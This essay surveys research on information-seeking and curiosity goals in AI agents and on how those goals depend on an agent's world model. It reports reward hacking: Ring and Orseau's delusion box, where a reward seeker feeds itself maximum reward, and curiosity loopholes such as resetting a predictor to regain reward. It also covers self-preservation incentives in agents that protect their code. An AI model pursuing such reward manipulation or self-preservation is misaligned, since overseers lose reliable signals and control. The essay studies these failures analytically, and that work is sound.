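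- A reward seeker programs the box to show the maximum reward. If its reward can range from 0 to 1 and it expects an average of 0.5 without the box, it does this once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- A goal seeker, whose goal is to observe a certain result, programs the box to show that result.
- A prediction seeker programs the box to show something predictable.
- A knowledge seeker wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Observations it wrote itself can't rule out anything about the world behind the box, so it has a reason to leave the box alone.

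In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can't fake knowledge because it already knows what it would be putting in. He thought knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent can also avoid self-delusion if its utility function refers to its model of the environment instead of its raw observations. But such a utility function may need translating when the model changes.

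Ring and Orseau's conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. The argument concerns an ideal agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, although its score still comes from an uninformed prior. It shows only that this agent won't use the box consistently. They expected a learning agent to behave similarly but didn't prove it.

The result also depends on scoring with the agent's current model and on a reliable memory. The prior used for scoring never changes, and the score covers the agent's complete history, including the programs it gave the box. If a later model were used for scoring and the agent could erase its memory, it could program the box with a story, forget the program, and then count the story as new information. The result also assumes unlimited computing power, because a limited agent could have the box run a long calculation and be surprised by the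 answer.

Orseau later corrected the result, telling Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In stochastic environments it seeks out noise, as the entropy seeker does, and he said one could well call this self-delusion. KL-KSA, a later agent by Orseau and colleagues, doesn't have this weakness, but its goal takes a lot of computation in practice. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), estimating information gain requires the agent to maintain a probability distribution over possible environments, which is hard at scale when the observations are images.

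Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. There, a reward seeker with a delusion box behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because it can give itself maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge seeker protects its code too, but survival isn't enough for its goal because it must still explore to gain knowledge.

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's memory instead. One of their environments lets the agent collect a batch of observations, deletes the second half, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats. The record always looks genuine because its actions are the ones the agent would have taken. With later scoring, the deleted half would count as new information each time the agent relearned it.

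A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing time. Orseau and Ring argue that the environment could then deceive a knowledge seeker only finitely many times, because forging a convincing history requires predicting the agent's actions. They acknowledge a gap in this argument, since the environment might be able to transform a real history into a false one without predicting anything. By contrast, the environment could deceive reward seekers and prediction seekers without limit.

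The problem is worse for an agent that knows its memory is unreliable. To work out what probably happened, it has to know how it acted, but how it acted depended on what it remembered at the time. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken. They suspect there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

### Agents outside their environments

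One reply is that none of this can happen to an ideal agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI, the ideal reward seeker, to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. The standard KL-KSA is also outside its environment. Nothing in the environment can alter its memory, prior or formula, so "the agent's own model" always refers to the same thing.

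This reply is correct about the mathematics, but it doesn't help an agent that runs on a physical computer. Everitt and colleagues note that agents with this outside view are typically ignorant ones. In the discussion under *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, one participant says that such an agent wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code, because it assumes it will remain AIXI. Another objects that AIXI's hypotheses include worlds containing a machine almost exactly like itself, so it could learn that the machine exists. But it would still have to treat damage to the machine as damage to itself. Orseau points out that an agent with the outside view can handle some dangers. As long as nothing can reach its "brain", it can foresee that a falling anvil would destroy its sensors and cut off its information.

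Realistic agents have to predict what their modified selves will do, so their world models must describe their own machinery. The most direct way to give AIXI such a model is to let its hypotheses explain its actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and show that it can fail at a very easy task, predicting an environment that repeats each of its actions back to it. For some sequence of actions, the total probability it gives to the correct responses falls to zero. An adversary has to choose the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose them itself. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments.

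With this design, an information seeker's own actions change its beliefs, so the designer has to decide whether information the agent gains about itself counts. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses about itself: that it always turns left, and that it turns left or right equally often. Turning right would prove the second hypothesis and gain the agent 1 bit, as a blue ball did in the urn example.

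Other designs handle self-prediction better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs an ideal agent whose hypotheses include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter favour a related approach but say it is unclear how such an agent, which has unlimited computing power, would treat its own improvement. These designs help an agent predict a world that contains it but don't determine which part of that world holds the information it should maximise.

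Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and treat the agent as something its environment computes and can modify. Orseau described the problem to Muehlhauser as finding the initial contents of a block of computer memory that would lead to the best future. Judging futures by an information-theoretic goal would require a model, but the block's contents, including any model the agent starts with, might soon change beyond recognition. Using the designer's prior would give a definite answer, but the goal would then refer to the designer's model rather than the agent's.

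### Finding "my model" in the world

If an agent has to find its own model in the physical world, the physical facts may not determine a unique one. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever a system keeps something within a target range, an observer can interpret the system as having beliefs about its environment. An interpretation assigns each internal state a set of possible states of the world. It is consistent if the system's state changes match how a reasoner who may forget things would update those beliefs.

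Many interpretations can fit the same system. For example, a one-bit memory might record the colour of the last ball drawn from an urn. An observer can read its two states as "the last ball was red" and "the last ball was blue", so the memory learns something from every draw. The observer can also read both states as "the last ball could have been either colour", so the memory never learns anything. Both readings are consistent, and even a doorstop can be read as having beliefs that never change.

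Virgo and colleagues say that the observer chooses where the agent's boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do and how it does it. Virgo et al. (2021) had already noted in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* that attributing Bayesian beliefs to a system involves some choice. The choice isn't completely free, because the system's behaviour has to support the interpretation. The 2025 paper also suggests that a numerical measure might rank some interpretations above others. An information seeker would then maximise information according to that measure, and someone would have to choose the measure.

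Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, looked for a physical definition of when a region of space accumulates knowledge, and found counterexamples to four candidates. If knowledge is mutual information with the rest of the world, a rock accumulates a great deal of it as light disturbs its electrons. Counting only digital information excludes the rock, but a video camera then accumulates more knowledge than a person does. An agent maximising this measure might do best to fill the world with cameras. Counting only information that guides action excludes an accurate map on a ship that sinks before anyone uses it.

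The boundary between agent and environment matters even for a well-designed agent, because the agent can store memory outside itself. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that some observations can reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its experiments, agents that could see paths through their surroundings needed less memory to learn a good policy. Suppose an information seeker writes "the urn matches A" in a notebook and clears its internal memory to save space. Reading the note afterward gains nothing if the notebook is part of the agent's model, but gains 1 bit under later scoring if the notebook is part of the environment.

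When an agent can copy itself, the amount of information it has gained depends on whether facts learned by several copies are counted more than once. Orseau asks how to identify an agent that has duplicated itself and split into parts across many computers. Suppose an information seeker can either make a thousand copies of itself that all look inside the same unlabelled urn, or stay single and look inside ten different urns, where each urn provides one bit. Adding up what each copy learns gives 1,000 bits for the copies and 10 for the single agent. Counting each fact only once gives 1 bit for the copies and 10 for the single agent, which reverses the ranking.

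Merging has no obvious score either. Suppose one copy has drawn a red ball from the urn and another a blue one, and their pooled evidence proves that the urn matches B. The copy that saw red had given B a probability of 1/3, so it gains 1.58 bits. The copy that saw blue already knew that the urn matched B, so it gains nothing. If the formula reads from a fixed place in memory, each copy can calculate its own gain, but an agent deciding whether to split and later merge has to know which copy will count as itself.

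## How much does representation matter in agents that have been built?

Researchers have built many agents that seek information or novelty, and in some experiments they kept the goal's formula the same and changed the representation that goes into it. Nearly all of these experiments compare separate agents that had different representations from the start, so they show how much a goal depends on its representation but give only indirect evidence of what would happen to one agent that changed its model partway through.

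### Curiosity on four kinds of features

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with curiosity as the main or only reward. The agent tries to predict what will follow its action $a_t$, and its reward is the squared error of the prediction:

$$r_t=\lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

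Here $x_t$ is the screen image, $f$ is the agent's prediction, and $\phi$ turns an image into a list of features. The study compared four choices of $\phi$ on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., then compared the best two on all 48 Atari games. It measured the agents' performance by game score, which the agents never saw.

| Features | Where they come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | Poor in every environment compared |
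| Random | A neural network with random weights that never change | Beat random play in 70% of Atari games |
| Inverse dynamics | A network that learns to tell which action led from one image to the next | Beat random play in 75% of Atari games, and beat random features in 55% |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | A network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them | Equal to or worse than the two above, and somewhat unstable |

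In every version the agent chose its actions from the same pixels, so only the representation behind the reward differed, which makes this an unusually clean test. Pixels contain all the information in the other features, yet an agent curious about pixels did badly, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated its prediction errors. The scores show that the agents behaved differently, but not which one best satisfied its own curiosity.

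Squared error depends on scale even more directly than entropy does. Suppose an agent's reward is the sum of its squared prediction errors on two features. If the errors are 2 and 0 in one room and 0 and 3 in another, the rewards are 4 and 9, so the agent prefers the second room. If someone records the first feature in units half as large, its error in the first room doubles to 4, that room's reward rises to 16, and the preference reverses. Rescaling every feature by the same factor would multiply all the rewards by a constant and leave the preference unchanged. Burda and colleagues standardised the features and the rewards, which keeps arbitrary units from affecting the result but is still a choice about how much each feature should count.

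They also wanted features that stay the same during training. Inverse-dynamics and VAE features keep changing as their networks learn, so the same event can earn a different reward later even if the agent has learned nothing new about it. Random features don't change, which may be why they did so well. However, agents trained on Mario's first level carried their skills to the second with either random or inverse-dynamics features, but only inverse-dynamics features helped on the third, where the colours change from day to night.

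### Counting what counts as new

A simpler form of curiosity rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) gave agents a reward of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for reaching a state for the $N$th time, on top of a reward for completing a task. When the agents saw a small grid of symbols, counting worked better than the three other exploration rewards in the study. Counting did poorly in most environments when the agents saw colour images of the same kinds of rooms. For these images, a hashing method grouped similar ones before counting them.

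A reward for taking varied actions suffered less from the switch. That reward uses the probabilities of the agent's actions, and the possible actions were the same in both conditions. But the comparison isn't as clean as the one by Burda and colleagues, because the agents also had to choose their actions based on images, which is harder whatever the reward.

Counting states can fail even with a simple representation. In one large empty room, many positions looked identical to the agent, so its counter treated them as one state. A counter can also treat too many observations as different. Viteri and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, a count-based bonus rewards an agent more for keeping a changing display active than for inspecting a machine, because the display supplies more distinct labels to count. An agent that grouped those labels together would lose this incentive.

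Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, found a case where the representation seemed to supply the novelty. One agent represented its state as its position and the direction it faced. The other used DreamerV3, which learns its own discrete codes for what it sees. Both used the same novelty formula, the negative logarithm of how often the agent had encountered a state. During the second agent's training, novelty led to less varied observations and actions than the other goals did. Its codes kept changing slightly, so its state could count as new even when it hadn't gone anywhere new.

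A change in representation can have a large effect on an agent's reward. A place that accounts for 100 of the agent's 1,000 steps has a novelty of 3.3 bits. If the agent's code for that place changes and the new code has a count of 1, the place's novelty rises to about 10 bits.

Information gain also behaved differently in the two agents, but its formula changed along with the representation. The first agent used the expected change in its predictions. The second used the relative entropy between its code for the current state before and after it saw the new observation. This measure counts learning where a randomly moving wall has gone as information, and the agent became fixated on such walls. This resembles the agent that learns from every toss of a fair coin because it models the coin as a list of fixed sequences.

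### Two sets of hypotheses for one maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports an experiment closer to the theory. The researchers ran the information seeker KL-KSA and two entropy seekers in the same maze with two different sets of hypotheses. In the first, the agent knows the layout of the maze and is unsure only which tile holds a reward dispenser. In the second, it is also unsure where the walls are and how many dispensers there are. The researchers couldn't list every possible maze, because even a 6-by-6 grid with two kinds of tile allows about 70 billion layouts.

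With the first set, KL-KSA has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser, so it wanders at random. The entropy seekers stay at the dispenser because its payouts are unpredictable. KL-KSA therefore explores only slightly more than they do. With the second set, all three explore more, and KL-KSA explores by far the most. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and went on to discover more than 90 percent of the maze. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* calls intrinsic motivation "highly model-dependent".

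Some of this difference is to be expected, since an agent that doesn't know where the walls are has more to find out. The two models make different predictions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of what an agent knows from the effect of how it represents that knowledge. But a designer who specified only "maximise information gain" would get a random walker with one model and a thorough explorer with the other.

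### Entropy of beliefs and entropy of visited states

The phrase "reduce entropy" leaves open which variable's entropy the agent should reduce. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, compared several answers using agents that learn a model with hidden states. At each step $t$, the agent has a belief $q_t$ about the current hidden state. Averaging these beliefs over an episode of $T$ steps gives $\bar q$, the distribution of states the agent thinks the world has visited. The two are related by

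$$H(\bar q)=\frac1T\sum_t H(q_t)+\frac1T\sum_t D(q_t\,\|\,\bar q)$$

The first term on the right is the agent's average uncertainty about the present, and the second measures how much its beliefs change over the episode. Suppose a particle spends half its time in each of two places, and the agent always knows which. The agent's belief entropy is zero, but the entropy of visited states is 1 bit. The agent therefore has a reason to stop the particle if its goal is to lower the entropy of visited states, but not if its goal is to lower belief entropy.

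Rhinehart and colleagues tested this in a two-room world with moving particles, which the agent could stop by tagging them. They also used an environment where the agent could trap a bouncing box and another where it could shoot approaching monsters. Their main method, IC2, penalises $D(q_t\,\|\,\bar q)$, using a running average for $\bar q$, so it reduces roughly the second term alone, although they describe its aim as reducing $H(\bar q)$. A separate reward, which they call niche creation, comes closer to reducing the whole of $H(\bar q)$.

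| What the agent tries to reduce | Particles stopped | Time the box was captured | Monsters killed per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise at its observations | 25% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Belief entropy | 6% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Entropy of visited states (niche creation) | 50% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Change in beliefs (IC2) | 95% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 61% | 54% | 14.2 |

The agent that reduced surprise often hid in the empty room. The one that reduced belief entropy saw the particles only about 1 percent of the time, although Rhinehart and colleagues had expected such an agent to gather information. Perhaps its model barely represented particles it couldn't see, which would have given it little reason to look for them. IC2 did far better than the others, but reducing the entropy of visited states did worse than acting at random in all three environments. The results strongly support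 the claim that the choice of variable matters, but they don't show that visited states are the right one.

### Six goals on one representation

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) did the reverse experiment, keeping the representation fixed and changing the goal. Their agents moved between numbered states in randomly generated networks of rooms and corridors. Some rooms were easy to enter and hard to leave, some had exits to many distant places, and in some the agent's actions had partly random results. The six goals were novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment (having many predictable options), a mix of surprise and varied action, and a preference for states that are hard to reach from elsewhere.

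Across 135 classes of environment, information gain was the best of the six goals on average for discovering states and learning an accurate model, while novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. An equal mix of the two came close to the best result on every measure. But the rankings depended heavily on the environment. In one set of 100-state worlds, novelty was among the best goals for discovering states when they lay in a line, and among the worst when they branched like a tree.

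Two goals can produce closely correlated rewards and still lead agents to behave differently. Gruaz and colleagues calculated all six rewards for an agent moving at random, and found a correlation of at least 0.87 between surprise and information gain while the agent was learning. But agents that sought surprise eventually spent much of their time in the room with random results, unlike agents that sought information gain, because the two rewards diverge once there is little left to learn.

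Even here the researchers had to decide what counted as a state. According to their analysis, a far-sighted novelty seeker tends in the long run to visit all states equally often. In a world of 100 states, a room with 16 of them would get 16 percent of the agent's visits. If the agent began to distinguish two versions of each state in that room, and could reach both equally easily, that would rise to about 28 percent.

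### Information gain in language models

Current work on language models often uses information gain as a training reward, usually alongside a reward for correct answers. One example is InfoReasoner, the document-search system in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*. InfoReasoner estimates how much a search reduces the entropy of the system's possible answers. It samples several answers with and without the retrieved documents, and a second language model groups answers that imply each other.

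The way answers are grouped affects the result. Suppose the model is asked where the band Buzzcocks formed, and gives Manchester half the probability, "Bolton" a quarter and "Bolton, England" a quarter. After a search, it gives the two Bolton answers half each. If the second model treats them as the same answer, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. If it treats them as different, the entropy falls only from 1.5 bits to 1, so the search is worth half as much.

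InfoReasoner doesn't train on this quantity, because a model could increase it by becoming confident in a wrong answer. It trains instead on the increase in the log probability of the dataset's correct answer. In the Bolton example, this reward is 1 bit under either grouping. The method raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 29.9 to 34.6 percent across seven question-answering tests. The reward seems useful for training, but it is a goal about particular facts, measured in bits. The dataset's makers chose the questions and the correct answers, and the system's designers chose how to group the answers.

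Other systems measure novelty or curiosity from the language model's own internal activity. *CURIO* (2026) rewards a model for errors in predicting its next internal state, and states that it doesn't model the scientific problem the model is working on. It also warns that training the features and the predictor together can make the features collapse to a constant. Every prediction would then be perfect, so the curiosity reward would be zero even though the model had learned nothing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards responses whose internal representations differ from those of other responses to the same prompt. It also has an optional bonus inspired by Schmidhuber's theory of compression.

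*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) compared three measures of novelty in training a small language model on mathematics. The resulting models averaged 48.9, 48.1 and 47.4 percent on five tests. The two lower scores came from different formulas applied to the same internal features. Ordinary training scored 45.6 percent, or 47.3 percent with four times as many steps, so the weakest novelty measure had almost no advantage over longer training. These gaps are much smaller than those between Rhinehart and colleagues' agents, perhaps because the reward for correct answers leads all the models to behave similarly.

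### Do networks converge on one representation?

If all capable agents ended up representing the world in the same way, the choice of representation would matter much less. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that neural networks' representations are converging. They measured similarity by checking whether items that are close together in one network's representation are also close together in another's. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more similar representations. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, even though one kind learns from text and the other from images. But the highest similarity between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong.

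Later work supports part of the hypothesis. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system to translate between the representations of different text models without any matched examples. For some pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the real ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This is good evidence that text models share a lot of structure, though they all learned from human writing.

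Two criticisms are particularly relevant to information goals. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can make nearly the same predictions, as measured by relative entropy, and still have dissimilar representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can score as more similar because of their size. After correction for this effect, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at similar distances.

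Two representations can agree about which things are neighbours and still give different entropies. An agent that recorded the lengths of tiles and one that recorded their areas would agree almost perfectly about which tiles are most alike, but the entropy seeker chose a different tile machine for each measure. Curiosity of the kind Burda and colleagues studied could also differ between two networks that agree about every neighbour, because squared prediction error depends on distances.

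Information gain stays the same under any invertible change of variable, so two representations could look completely different and still give the same value. But a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that each representation contains everything in the other. Two networks could agree about nearly every image and differ only in whether they distinguish crimson from scarlet, and an experiment might reveal only which of those colors an object is. To assign the same information gain to an experiment, the agents would also have to agree about their hypotheses, including what they treat as noise, and similarity scores don't measure this. Convergence probably makes large disagreements less common, especially about prominent features of the world, but it doesn't guarantee that two agents will rank their experiments the same way.

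### Changing one agent's model midway

None of these studies replaces a trained agent's whole world model, keeps the formula for its goal, and checks whether the agent still ranks its actions the same way. The drifting codes in Mantiuk and colleagues' agent are fairly close to such a test, but they changed gradually and nobody controlled the change.

*What You Think is What You See* (2026) describes a more abrupt change to one part of an agent. The agent is a vision-language model that earns a curiosity reward, on top of its task reward, when a small network fails to predict the output of the model's visual encoder. The small network learns so quickly that the curiosity reward fades before the encoder has finished adapting. When this reward stays low for long enough, the training program resets the small network to random values and keeps the encoder. Prediction errors can then rise again,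 raising the reward, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that could reset the small network itself would have the same loophole as the agent that damages and repairs its compressor.

In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) propose making such changes the goal. Their agent would keep a library of representations and try to maximise its ability to alter the library in varied but predictable ways. Their example is an imagined agent that learns melodies and combines old musical patterns into new ones. The value of a library would depend on which edits the agent could make, so someone would have to choose the list of edits, as someone now chooses the list of states.

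A small system would be enough for a direct test. Researchers could let KL-KSA explore the maze with the model in which only the dispenser's location is unknown, then, once it finds the dispenser, switch it to the model in which the walls are also unknown. To separate the effect of the new model's form from the effect of lost knowledge, they could run a second version in which the new model starts with everything the agent already knows about the maze. Judging by how the separate agents behaved, the agent in the first version would probably stop walking randomly and start exploring again. In the second, it should keep walking randomly unless the new model has introduced something else to learn.

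## Are information goals the only ones that survive, and would surviving make them common?

If KL-KSA kept its goal through such a test, that wouldn't show that information goals are special, because other goals might survive it too. Even if no other goal did, it wouldn't follow that many agents would end up with information goals.

### Goals about observations

Suppose an agent has one sensor, which shows a digit at each step, and its goal is to see a 7 as often as possible. The goal needs no translation when the agent adopts new physics, because it refers only to the digits. This kind of goal also survives some changes that information gain doesn't. An agent that wants to see heads expects 1.5 heads from three coin tosses whether it models them as tosses of one fair coin or as eight equally likely fixed sequences, but KL-KSA's expected information gain differs between the two models. More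 computing power wouldn't change the value of a 7 either.

This goal is arbitrary. A goal of seeing 8s would survive every change equally well, so we can't judge whether a goal is worth having by whether it survives. De Blanc noted that AIXI also avoids ontological crises by maximising a reward that is part of what it observes. He rejected the approach because people who build agents care about what happens in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it, as Ring and Orseau's goal seeker does with the delusion box.

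A goal about observations can fail when the sensors change. If a designer replaces the digit display with a camera, someone has to decide which images count as a 7, much as the diamond maker had to decide about carbon-14. KL-KSA doesn't need that decision, because it can put the probabilities of the new images straight into its formula. The designer could also avoid the problem by giving the agent a separate reward channel and keeping it the same through every upgrade.

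### Goals about computations

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proposes goals about which computations the universe runs. Its agents reason with sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. Each hypothesis links what programs output to facts about the physical world, and different hypotheses can use entirely different physical states. A goal defined on one hypothesis's physical states would be undefined on another's, so Kosoy and Appel define goals on the programs instead. An agent that wants diamonds, for example, would care about simulations of the physics that its designer used to define diamond.

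The agent then must work out which programs its universe is running. Suppose it doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. According to its physical theory, a lamp is green with probability 0.8 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if the output is 0. The two distributions overlap by half, so the agent can conclude that there is at least a 0.5 probability that the program is running. If the lamp behaved the same way for either output, it would give no evidence that the program was running. After doing this for each hypothesis, the agent can ignore the physical states and compare hypotheses by the computations they imply.

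This seems to keep the goal defined when the agent's model of physics changes. But the designer still has to write the program that defines diamond, and carbon-14 counts only if that program covers it. A computer running the simulation would presumably count too, though most people who want diamonds don't want simulated ones. The goal's value can also change with the model, because a more detailed physical description can include computations that a coarser one leaves out.

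The theory restricts what an agent can value. An agent can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look at the physics might always reveal it. The agent therefore can't treat the running of a computation as bad in itself. If it wanted to prevent a simulation, it would have to assume that the simulation might be running no matter what it did. A selfish agent has to treat its own death as the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself as an improvement. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, because people can imagine worlds they would call worse than nothing. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every known solution required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

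### Any goal can be written in bits

Information goals are also harder to separate from other goals than they look. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, shows that maximising any utility function is equivalent to minimising an expected code length. For a utility function $u$ over finitely many outcomes, define a reference distribution

$$P_u(x)=\frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}2^{u(x')}$$

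The best code for this distribution gives outcome $x$ a length of

$$-\log_2 P_u(x)=\log_2 Z-u(x)$$

The first term is the same for every outcome, so each extra unit of utility shortens the code by exactly one bit. For an agent that can make up to three paperclips and values each one equally, the code looks like this:

| Paperclips made | Utility | Reference probability | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
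| 0 | 0 | 1/15 | 3.91 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 2/15 | 2.91 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 4/15 | 1.91 bits |
| 3 | 3 | 8/15 | 0.91 bits |

An agent that minimises the expected length of this code is a paperclip maximiser. With a different reference distribution, the same instruction would produce an agent that makes staples or saves souls.

The expected code length also splits into two familiar quantities. If an action leads to outcomes with distribution $p$, then

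$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[-\log_2 P_u(x)\right]=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,P_u)$$

The agent therefore tries to make the world predictable and to make it resemble the reference distribution. Suppose it can either make two paperclips for certain or take an even gamble between none and three. The gamble has lower relative entropy, 1.41 bits against 1.91, but it also has 1 bit of entropy, while the certain option has none. The agent chooses the certain option because its total is 1.91 bits, compared with 2.41 for the gamble. The certain option also has the higher expected utility, 2 against 1.5.

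With infinitely many outcomes, the sum $Z$ can be infinite. Wentworth responds in the comments on the post by comparing only the differences between code lengths, which stay finite. Another commenter thought the equivalence close to trivial. If a world has $2^{100}$ possible states and an agent dislikes a random quarter of them, satisfying the agent shortens the description of the world only from 100 bits to 99.58, so calling this compression adds little to saying that the agent gets what it wants.

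That objection seems right that the word "compression" explains little, and it counts against any claim that goals survive because they are stated in bits. If Tegmark's AI had expressed its goal about souls as a code length, the goal would still have become undefined when the AI found that there were no souls, because the reference distribution would have assigned probabilities to numbers of saved souls. KL-KSA avoids this problem because it takes its probabilities from the model it uses for prediction. Wentworth's reference distribution represents preferences rather than predictions, so a new model may not contain the things those preferences are about.

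The preferred observations in active inference have the same role. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, says that in practice they work much like a reward function added for the purpose. Kiefer also describes a version in which the agent doesn't need a separate list of preferences, because its preferred distribution is the one its predictive model gives on average, before the agent has chosen an action.

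That version could supply new preferences whenever the model changed, but they would depend on the agent's habits. If the agent with the three urns expected to draw from each equally often, it would expect red 75 percent of the time. With that as its preferred distribution, it would draw from urn A. If it expected to draw from urn B nine times in ten and to split the remaining draws equally between the other two, it would expect red about 54 percent of the time and would choose the unlabelled urn. The preferences stay defined in both cases, but it is hard to call them a goal the agent has kept.

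### Does changing models push goals in one direction?

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and diagonality, her name for the opposite view that final goals converge as intelligence increases. She expects an agent's values to change as it becomes more intelligent, but she doesn't expect all agents to end up with the same values.

One of Taylor's arguments starts from ontological crises. Paperclips may be a natural category for a mind of roughly human intelligence but not for one far beyond it. Translating a goal into a new world model would be easy if each new model agreed with the old one and only added detail, but physics hasn't developed that way. She compares the change to learning that a house has more rooms than you believed and that they are connected differently. Lining up the two floor plans means distorting one of them. Taylor has found no satisfactory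 way to translate utility functions between such models, though she says that a good solution would change her mind.

If she is right, some goals are harder to keep than others, but we can't tell from her argument what replaces the goals that agents lose. She roughly guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is 3 degrees, which would be close to full convergence. She admits it's unclear what the angle measures, and one reader guessed 60 degrees.

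Another of her arguments comes closer to favouring information goals. A goal takes less code to specify if it reuses parts that the agent's mind already has. KL-KSA's goal reuses the probabilities that the agent calculates for prediction, whereas a goal about diamond needs a definition of diamond. A process that favoured short descriptions might therefore favour information gain. But by the same reasoning, it would favour the goal of seeing 7s at least as much, because that goal needs only a sensor and a counter.

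People usually get through large changes in their world view. In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, Gillis thinks this is because a human mind doesn't have one fixed utility function. Different moods and trains of thought work on a new idea separately, and the values of those that cope better spread when the parts recombine. Gillis thinks that any mind capable of radical science must let its values drift in this way, perhaps towards common attractors. One candidate is keeping as many options open as possible. Another, close to an information goal, is rationality itself, which people first value as a means and may come to value as an end.

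Values probably don't have to drift. De Blanc's corridor agent kept its goal by translating it into its new world model, and an agent that wants 7s faces no crisis when its model changes. Human minds show only that drift is one way to survive such a change. Gillis also leaves open whether the attractors exist.

The goal of keeping options open wouldn't be stable either, because the number of options depends on the agent's model. Kiefer discusses a standard measure, empowerment, which is the largest mutual information an agent can create between its actions and its later observations. Suppose one room has four buttons that each show a different shade of red, and another has two buttons, one for red and one for blue. An agent that distinguishes the shades has 2 bits of empowerment in the first room and 1 bit in the second. If it stops distinguishing the shades, its empowerment in the first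 room falls to zero and it prefers the second, so agents that all adopted this goal could still want different things.

### What replaces a broken goal?

Surviving would make information goals common only if some process replaced the goals that break and chose information goals over the alternatives. Neither happens automatically. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model made of everyday objects. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics. The robot's utility function was not written for the new kind of input, so it returns an error and the robot crashes without adopting an information goal or any other replacement.

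The agent itself is unlikely to supply a replacement goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that an agent can judge a proposed new goal only by its current one, as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues do, so a paperclip maximiser will usually keep its goal. If the current goal has become undefined, the agent has no standard for judging a new one, and so has no more reason to choose a goal about information than a goal about 7s.

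An agent could have a fallback goal built in. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had always been to maximise paperclips only until it found something worthier. Similarly, an agent that turns to gathering information when paperclips become undefined must have had a two-part goal from the beginning, and somebody or some training process must have put the second part there.

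An agent would sometimes change a working goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. Most theories of rational choice imply that it should agree. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses environments like this to argue that some goals and levels of intelligence are incompatible in some environments, though not in all. Bostrom lists other reasons to change a goal, such as winning the trust of trading partners or freeing the storage used by a part of the goal that will rarely matter. These reasons depend on what others want or on how much storage a goal needs, and none of them favours information goals in particular.

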